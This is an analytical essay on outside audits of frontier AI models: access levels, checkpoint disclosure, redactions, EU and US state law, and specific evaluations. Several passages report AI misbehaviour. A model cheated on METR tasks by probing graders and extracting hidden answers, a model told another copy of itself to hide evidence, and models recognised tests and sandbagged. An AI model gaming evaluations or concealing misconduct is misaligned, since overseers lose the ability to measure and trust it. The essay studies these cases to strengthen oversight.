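A developer whose approval is required before a report can be published has more power than one that can only redact it, because it can block the conclusions as well as the evidence. Anthropic's first tier requires this approval. The requirement is easiest to justify for work like SecureBio's current review of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where a careless detail could help someone make such a weapon, but a right to remove dangerous details would protect the public equally well without giving Anthropic control over SecureBio's conclusions. Anthropic has let SecureBio publish a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so the requirement does not always prevent publication.

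Developers may also ask auditors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles OpenAI published in September, which would give developers time to fix problems before auditors publish them. Computer security researchers likewise usually let a company fix a hole before attackers can read about it. However, an open-ended delay could postpone a damaging report until after a release, when fewer people would act on it.

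METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November, a week after the assessment ended. The findings from the OpenAI pilot came out more than ten weeks after it ended. OpenAI says it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards by then, so the delay may have served its purpose, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A fixed publication deadline that gives the auditor time to check the fixes would protect users without letting the developer choose the date.

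Transluce accepted the most unusual restriction, which bars it from publishing results about any internal-only model. From early December, it will have access to at least one such model, including its raw chain of thought. The restriction lets OpenAI keep competitors from learning what the unreleased model can do, while Transluce can still test it, which many auditors cannot. But the public will see Transluce's results only for released models, even if the internal one behaves badly.

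If Ashdown's auditor accepted the same condition and tested all three models, it could find the company-wide rate of 3.7 harmful tasks per 1,000 but could publish only the public model's rate of 1 per 1,000.

Transluce has two ways to limit the harm from OpenAI's restrictions. First, it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see the results for the internal model. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Second, it may tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If this permission covers internal-only models, Transluce could warn readers in one sentence that the published results do not represent those models.

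### What each side wants

Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. An embedded evaluator poses a greater risk to those secrets than a tester who only sends prompts, because someone who reads the training code may learn how to build the model. CNA reports that Anthropic became more open as its talks with evaluators went on, which suggests that it found at least some of its earlier demands unnecessary.

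Developers' security concerns have a basis in real incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. The company attributed this to the testers' configurations and controls, combined with the growing abilities of its models. Every additional organisation that runs a powerful model with lowered safeguards is another place where such an accident could happen. This is a strong reason to make auditors work on the developer's premises, with its equipment and under supervision, but a much weaker reason to restrict which employees they may talk to or what they may publish about the limits on their work.

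OpenAI also told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. The company says it developed its protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. Starting small is reasonable when a mistake could expose a company's most valuable code. But the argument was stronger in July than in November, when OpenAI had completed one pilot and Anthropic had given METR broader access.

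On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that, for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

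Private interviews are useful because auditors can't request evidence they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help auditors find their blind spots. Conversations on a company's internal chat system can also help, for example when someone mentions a model that isn't on any list. Employees are less likely to volunteer such information if they must speak in front of a manager or through a company contact.

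Auditors and developers disagree less about publication than their public dispute suggests. METR demands only the right to tell readers when information is missing and whether it mattered, not the right to publish trade secrets. Developers can grant this with little risk to security, except where describing a redaction would reveal the secret. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will document the conditions of its work in its final report, using a published standard called AEF-1.

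Auditors and developers disagree more deeply about access. Auditors want to search widely for problems nobody has thought of, while developers want to know in advance which systems they must open and to whom. A written scope can list known risks, but a problem like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have been on anyone's list in June.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-level access. When OpenAI announced its four agreements two months later, many AI safety researchers said they fell far short of that pledge. Von Arx pointed out that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

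thezvi welcomes the agreements as voluntary work by credible organisations, but thinks that they clearly do not fulfil the pledge. He adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had seemed to want such a check in September. The principles that Constantin describes put independent assessment of safety cases first among four priorities. A safety case is a structured argument that a company manages the risks of some activity adequately, and OpenAI wanted assessors to ask whether its teams had actually met the conditions set out in one. Transluce will see some safety case documentation, but its task is to review OpenAI's tests of its models, not the conduct of its staff.

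OpenAI replies that the access is deep. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts, wrote that assessors will see some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Her statement and the critics' complaint can both be true, since an auditor can see very sensitive material about one training run and nothing about the next. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. thezvi finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise when it said this.

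The best evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and gains nothing by understating its access. OpenAI had therefore not kept the pledge for Transluce by November, and given the restrictions on Apollo's contacts and METR's scope, it probably had not kept it for them either.

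Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed went further, arguing that the November agreements retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. The three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, they were apparently dismissed for sharing information improperly while collaborating with outsiders on safety, though thezvi does not say whether this was justified.

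One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. Boise State Public Radio reports that he called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

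The former employees had seen the negotiations from the inside, and their description of the terms matches what Transluce and Apollo have published. Having just lost their jobs, they may judge their former employer harshly, and they can't know what OpenAI will offer next year. OpenAI answered the criticism by saying that standards do not yet exist and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That explains why it might start with less than it promised, but not why Altman promised more.

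The dismissals could affect the audits even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outside safety researchers may tell an auditor less, even about things the rules allow them to discuss. Apollo could then hear fewer concerns in its interviews than OpenAI's staff have, and it would have no refused request or redaction to report.

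OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and some assessors have already discussed a second. OpenAI plans a follow-up of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027, which would cover more models and give Transluce deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests and information on how test results influence release decisions. The details are not final, so OpenAI could still let Transluce choose whom it interviews and publish at least a general conclusion about internal-only models.

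## What laws and public agreements require

Under a contract, an auditor gets only the access the developer agreed to. A law can force a developer to give access to a model, and can punish it for refusing or misleading. Few laws yet control which model and version an auditor gets. The European Union can demand access to a particular model, but American state laws mostly cover a company's procedures and the auditors' qualifications.

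### The European Commission's power to test

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts the European Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model for two reasons. It can check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the documents the office requested are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, for example after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel.

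The Commission decides when to test and whether to appoint independent experts to do it. Its request for access must give the reasons, a deadline and the fines for not complying. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, where it can find out which versions exist.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission published more detailed rules in draft in March 2026 and adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

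Under these rules, the Commission specifies the components it wants and the conditions of access. It can ask for the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". If the Commission wanted to measure what Ashdown's public model can do, Ashdown would probably breach that duty by supplying the model only behind a strict filter.

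The regulation doesn't mention checkpoints, release candidates or versions with safeguards turned off. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) had asked the Commission to state that its powers cover a model both with its guardrails and before the developer applies safety mitigations, but the Commission did not add the wording. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

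For safeguards, the omission may matter little. Experts who have a model's weights can train away its refusals. If Ashdown's employees use a helpful-only model, the Commission can also ask for the same access. The omission matters more for other checkpoints and internal-only models. The Commission can't learn how checkpoint 4 behaved from checkpoint 10's weights. Ashdown could argue that its internal coding model is not "the general-purpose AI model concerned", especially since the Act's duties centre on models placed on the EU market. The Commission would then have to know that the internal model exists and make a separate case for seeing it.

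The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage.

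The Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. It has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine, and each request for access to a model restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. However, somebody has to notice the deception first, so a fine is a weak deterrent against swapping checkpoints when nobody could detect the swap.

The Commission also has no obligation to test any particular model. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. With too few staff, the Commission would have to use its strongest power sparingly.

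### The Code of Practice

Routine outside testing in the EU depends on the Code. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code normally requires signatories to have qualified external evaluators test an advanced model before it goes on the market. Signatories must give these evaluators "adequate access", which includes, where appropriate, the chain of thought, the model's internal activations, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A developer without such a version therefore doesn't have to make one.

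The evaluators must also get enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a developer that allowed ten days would not automatically break the Code, but it would have to explain why ten days were enough.

The developer initially decides what is "adequate", and the chapter does not require the tested checkpoint to be the one released. Other duties reduce the risk that the two will differ in important ways. Tests must match the tools and surrounding software that the developer expects the model to have in use, so a bare harness would not be enough for a product with many tools. Before release, the developer must also send the AI Office a report describing the versions it will offer or use, how their risks differ, and what access the evaluators had. The AI Office can then look for differences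 that the evaluators could not have seen between the tested version and the product.

The Code is much more precise about access after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with regard to each systemic risk. They must also provide that version's chain of thought, if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

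Ashdown would have little room to choose a flattering checkpoint under this rule. Checkpoint 10 is the only one on the market, so Ashdown could not substitute checkpoint 7. But the rule doesn't cover the two internal-only models, and access begins only once the public is using the product.

Evaluators who get access after release also have publication rights that many private contracts lack. If they follow the developer's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, the developer can't retaliate against them or, unless the circumstances are exceptional, delay their findings by more than 30 business days. A developer could not block these findings indefinitely through a right of approval like the one Anthropic has over its first-tier evaluators.

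The duty to arrange external testing before release has two exceptions. One applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also fail to find any because its terms deter them.

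The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question, or know of any difference in behaviour or safeguards likely to make it materially more dangerous. A model that qualifies is also exempt from the duty to give access after release.

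A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic trained all three together and showed that Opus was safe, it could avoid much of the work for the other two by giving them similar safeguards. Evaluators would then avoid repeating nearly the same test on weaker models, but the Code requires the developer to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

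The weakness of this exception is that the developer makes the comparison, mostly with its own tests. Quick benchmarks can miss behavioral faults like those in the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot. A developer that already knew of such a fault could not use the exception, but outside evaluators are useful partly because they find faults the developer doesn't know about. The reference model doesn't need to have been tested externally either. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

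### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. The auditor doesn't have to test any models.

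Under the bill that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also reports this requirement. The bill doesn't specify whether "materials" includes a working model, or which version. An auditor could argue that it can't judge the developer's risk assessments without repeating some tests, while the developer could reply that the written results are enough.

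The Illinois text handles internal-only models better than the EU's. A model counts as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, even if the company never releases it. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers risks from using such models internally, and the auditor checks whether they comply with it. These developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

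If Ashdown used enough computing power to train its two internal-only models, the auditor could therefore ask for the records on both. The auditor might discover that Ashdown skipped a promised test, but would not learn what the test would have found. If the coding model fell below the computing threshold, the law would not cover it, no matter how freely Ashdown let it change the company's software.

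Developers can still give auditors a model before release. Under the senate's text, supplying a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so Ashdown could give auditors an unfinished checkpoint without publishing the transparency report required at release.

The penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The senate's text allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.01% of revenue. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. They can also be fined for failing to have the audit done, but withholding material from the auditor isn't listed as a separate violation. The attorney general might have to argue that an audit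 done without the necessary material doesn't meet the law's requirements.

Two California laws from September 2026 deal with who the auditors are. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law directs the state to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" qualified to assess AI models, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

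These laws could make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but incompetent assessor, though a qualified one can still be misled by an unrepresentative checkpoint. California's earlier frontier law and New York's RAISE Act don't require independent audits, so neither gives outside auditors access to a particular model.

### Voluntary agreements with governments

The British and American government institutes test models but lack the Commission's power to demand access to them. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter noted that UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, though it has recruited leading technical experts from AI companies.

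Voluntary testing can still produce good evidence. UK AISI received the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview without a legal order. Developers benefit from the institutes' expertise, particularly in cybersecurity, and may share more with a tester that can't fine them.

However, the developer still makes the final decision about which models to share and when. It can offer a model after release instead of before, or withhold one it uses only internally, and an institute without legal powers can only object or decline to take part. The White House Accord is voluntary too, and the rights of OpenAI's embedded assessors come from their contracts, which can exclude whole models.

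### Arguments over legal powers

Legal powers are most useful against a developer that would otherwise refuse access. Uuk argues that some systemic risks can't be detected through an API, and cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, an evaluation METR itself said was "not robust to sandbagging". Defining the Commission's powers in detail also makes long court battles over access less likely. Because the Commission appoints the experts, they have less reason than a developer's own contractors to worry about being invited back.

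CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected to the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted the Commission to use model access only as a last resort and to prefer APIs, because deeper access could expose trade secrets. It called access equal to that of employees a "dangerous precedent".

As with private audits, the risk of leaks is a good reason to limit access to weights and source code, but not to stop the Commission from choosing which versions to examine. The final regulation keeps employee-level access as an option but requires experts to maintain security protocols and declare their interests. Developers may also raise concerns about an expert's independence or competence.

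The two sides disagreed most directly about logs. The Commission can require a developer to turn off logging while the Commission tests its model. Uuk supports this because a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. A developer that learned the questions could also use them to choose which checkpoint to submit for the next evaluation. CCIA Europe replies that companies need logs to detect intruders and comply with other laws, and it proposes controlled testing environments that keep the logs.

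Both concerns are reasonable, and the final text allows the Commission to disable logging only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. In many cases the developer could record who connected and when, but not the questions or answers, which would help it trace a theft without seeing the test.

Audits are also expensive, and few people are qualified to do them. Uuk acknowledges the shortage and suggests that the Commission accept experts who come straight from AI companies until August 2028. Illinois will need auditors for every large developer from January 2028. At a committee hearing reported in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added requirements for auditors, but these don't increase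 the number of experts. If the same few people have to cover every developer, they will have less time to examine several versions of each model.

Legal powers don't guarantee that the public learns more, either. Uuk asked for a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation, but the final regulation does not include one. The Commission could examine a model more deeply than METR did at Anthropic but still publish less about it.

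Rules can also go out of date quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Code's chairs drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Illinois's threshold is ten times higher but also fixed, and developers may find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power.

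This is a good argument against writing today's training methods into law, but a weak one against mentioning versions at all. The Code's phrases "most capable" and "fewest safety mitigations" would still make sense if developers stopped making helpful-only models or changed how they train models. Legislators could cover internal-only models in the same way, by requiring access to the most capable model a company uses, even if that model is not for sale.

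## What is published about the version tested

Most people learn about an outside test from a few paragraphs in the developer's system card or from the auditor's own report. Readers can judge whether a finding applies to the product only if those documents describe the tested version. Sometimes even its name is unclear. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, explained in a LessWrong comment that the tested model was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the post should have said so.

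### What a reader needs to know

To decide whether a finding carries over to the system in use, a reader needs to know:

- which checkpoint the auditor tested, by a name or date that distinguishes it from others
- how it relates to the released one, including any training in between
- the configuration, meaning the safeguards, system prompt, tools, harness and reasoning effort
- when access began and ended, and how many working days the auditor spent on tests
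- what the auditor asked for and did not get
- what the developer removed from the report, and whether it affected the conclusions
- whether anyone repeated any of the tests on the final model

An auditor can describe the version it tested in a few sentences. Ashdown's auditor could write: "We tested checkpoint 8 from 2 to 13 March, with the filter off and the product's system prompt in place. Ashdown released checkpoint 10 after two more rounds of refusal training. It declined our request for checkpoint 9 and removed nothing from this report. On 20 March we repeated the hacking tests on checkpoint 10, with similar results." A reader could then rely on the hacking results but treat the refusal rates as out of date.

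Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Unless its system card specifies otherwise, a result refers to the final snapshot, which is the public version. However, many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Choosing the highest score is cautious, so these results are suitable for ruling out a danger, but not for comparing the product with another company's.

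### Releases from 2025 and 2026

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects public statements about how long outside auditors had access to new models. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the original sources. The entries for UK AISI and Apollo Research on Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. However, the compilation credits to "Stein et al." a sentence that appears in the first footnote of the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which looks like a misattribution.

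The Future of Life Institute has compared developers' practices with the EU's Code of Practice, relying partly on the companies' own answers to a survey. In the table below, a dash means the source's account of the test doesn't give the detail.

| Model and auditor | Version | Length of access | Safeguards | Raw chain of thought | Retest on the final model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
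| GPT-5, several auditors | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Three weeks at most | On, off and helpful-only | — | Auditors had final candidates | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots | A week or less | — | — | Anthropic compared the findings with its own for the final model | Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
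| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | First checkpoint on 4 November 2025 | Two weeks | — | — | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | Early snapshot | Three working days of tests | — | — | UK AISI confirmed that the findings appear to hold | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research | Early checkpoint, and another two days later | From 24 January 2026 | — | — | No formal assessment | Anthropic |
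| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 2 to 9 April 2026 | — | — | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | — | On and off | Yes | METR had the final checkpoint | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR | — | — | — | — | — | METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unnamed auditors | Preview 05-06 | More than three weeks, at most five | Filters off | — | — | Future of Life Institute |

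The rows for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's quotations of METR and OpenAI, so they are less certain than the rows taken from original documents. For Opus 5.5, METR's evaluation list gives only the date, 22 September 2026, and that METR worked in partnership with the developer.

Even the lengths of access are hard to compare. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. For METR's work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, miclchen quotes a figure of 15 days from the system card and three weeks from METR. These agree only if OpenAI counted working days. Among the tests in the table with a stated length, only Google's could have reached the Code's 20 business days.

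Google's row also combines the longest and the deepest access any tester had, though the same tester may not have had both. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's own experts write the reports and rate the severity of what outside testers find. Readers can't compare those reports with the testers' own accounts, because Google does not name the testers.

xAI told the institute that outside testers had a version of Grok 4 without refusal training or filters for more than five weeks, and that the version it released was the one used in the final round of safety tests. This looks like the most generous access of all, and it would answer two of a reader's most important questions, but xAI didn't name the testers either, so nobody can ask them to confirm it.

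Published lengths of access may not be typical. miclchen included only tests whose length is public and warns that many others exist. Developers may be more willing to publish a length they are proud of, although Anthropic did disclose that UK AISI had only three days.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight full working days before the release, and miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated it had less time than that.

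In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act outside tests.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. Anthropic published a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed, which ends with a warning that the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

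Apollo's refusal to give an assessment was more informative than a report saying only that it had found nothing egregious, which many readers would have taken as a pass. Anthropic also deserves some credit for including Apollo in the system card, since readers would not otherwise have known that an experienced auditor had tried and found the evidence too weak. But Anthropic still released the model without the assessment.

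More time might not have been enough. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects black-box tests for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's own researchers could inhibit the model's internal representations of being in a test and then repeat their behavioural audits, which an auditor who can only send prompts cannot do.

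UK AISI also tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, for three working days, and did publish findings. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research when the model seemed to be working inside an AI developer, and found none. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. Apollo had observed high levels of this behaviour in Opus 4.6. The two organisations ran different tests, perhaps on different checkpoints. Anthropic calls both versions "early" but doesn't say whether they were the same, so readers can't tell what caused the difference.

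A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. UK AISI listed evaluation awareness as a limitation of its work, along with the small number of sabotage scenarios it tested. Finding no sabotage in these tests is therefore only modest evidence that the model wouldn't attempt it in real use.

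UK AISI later confirmed that its findings appeared to apply to the final model as well as the snapshot. The system card doesn't say whether UK AISI reran all, some or none of its tests, so readers can't tell how much weight to give the confirmation. Apollo's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4 had no such confirmation.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in more detail than most auditors do. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to the questionnaire METR had used for its Frontier Risk Report. METR doesn't say how long it had access or what "railfree" means. The word presumably refers to a version without safeguards, but it's unclear whether OpenAI only switched off filters or also removed the refusal training.

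METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

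The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

Changing the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, probably much more than switching between two late checkpoints would have. Readers can see this because METR published all three figures. If it had published only the lowest, the estimate would have seemed more precise than it was, even with a perfect description of the checkpoint.

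METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on evidence OpenAI chose to provide.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed fewer, because that model could have learned to evade detection. An auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems, not just the model, to find out whether it had.

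METR begins its report by disclosing that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

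METR attached the same kind of note to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The note takes little effort to write and gives readers information they could not get from the test results. An informal understanding offers weak protection if a finding is seriously damaging, so readers should know that METR had nothing more formal.

### Three reporting schemes

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. It also recommends that, where relevant, evaluators get system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. miclchen quotes its statement that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems.

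METR's access to Sol seems to have met the technical requirement, since METR had a final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought, which suit a test of capabilities. METR also received some of OpenAI's benchmark scores. But the length of access isn't published, so readers can't tell whether METR had close to 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues' access levels combine depth of access, information and time:

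| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, and filters that the auditor can switch off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, tools, and safeguards with their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also further training on the auditor's data, control over how the model picks each word, and word probabilities | Also settings used in the product and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
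| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal activity and to its filters | Also a detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the EU Code and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models. They recommend AL2 for significant jumps in capability and consider it clearly feasible for developers.

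METR's test of Sol doesn't fit exactly into any level. It included most of the model access in AL1, but METR lists no earlier checkpoints and doesn't say how long its access lasted. UK AISI spent three days testing Opus 4.6, and if its access lasted only that long, the test didn't meet AL1's time requirement. A single label would not show which condition a test failed to meet, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers need not offer the same level on every dimension. Auditors should therefore report each dimension separately. They must also name the tested version, since no level specifies it.

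STREAM, the third scheme, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under it, reports should clearly explain what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results informed the developer's decisions. Charnock and colleagues cite it as a template that lets developers describe their methods and results more thoroughly without publishing dangerous details.

STREAM doesn't cover METR's test of Sol, which concerned software and research tasks. The test would still do fairly well by STREAM's principles, because METR explains how it defined cheating, how each scoring rule changed the result and how uncertain each figure is. STREAM would apply directly to SecureBio's biological tests of GPT-5.5. With both STREAM and AEF-1, readers would know how SecureBio ran those tests and what conditions it worked under.

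### Redaction statements

In a "redaction summary statement" at the top of its Frontier Risk Report, METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had removed something important, METR would have issued a "qualified" statement instead. Financial auditors use the same word when they can vouch for a company's accounts only with reservations.

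This statement is a good model for other auditors because it covers the whole report and readers see it before the findings. But METR decides what counts as important, and it did not qualify the statement when companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an auditor can explain redactions in more detail. It reviews Anthropic's own assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act covertly in ways that later led to catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted text and assessed the general nature and scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

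Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, which is how Anthropic had described it. METR would have labelled the public-safety redaction as both public safety and operational security. It thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside, but that publishing any of the five would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. METR (2025) had likewise found the redactions in Anthropic's previous sabotage report justified on balance.

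METR's explanation of the five passages Anthropic removed gives readers who trust METR good reason not to suspect a cover-up, which they might do if they knew only about the removals. An auditor who can't do a full review could at least list the kinds of material missing, as Sato did for METR's GPT-5 report. In its review of that report, OpenAI had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

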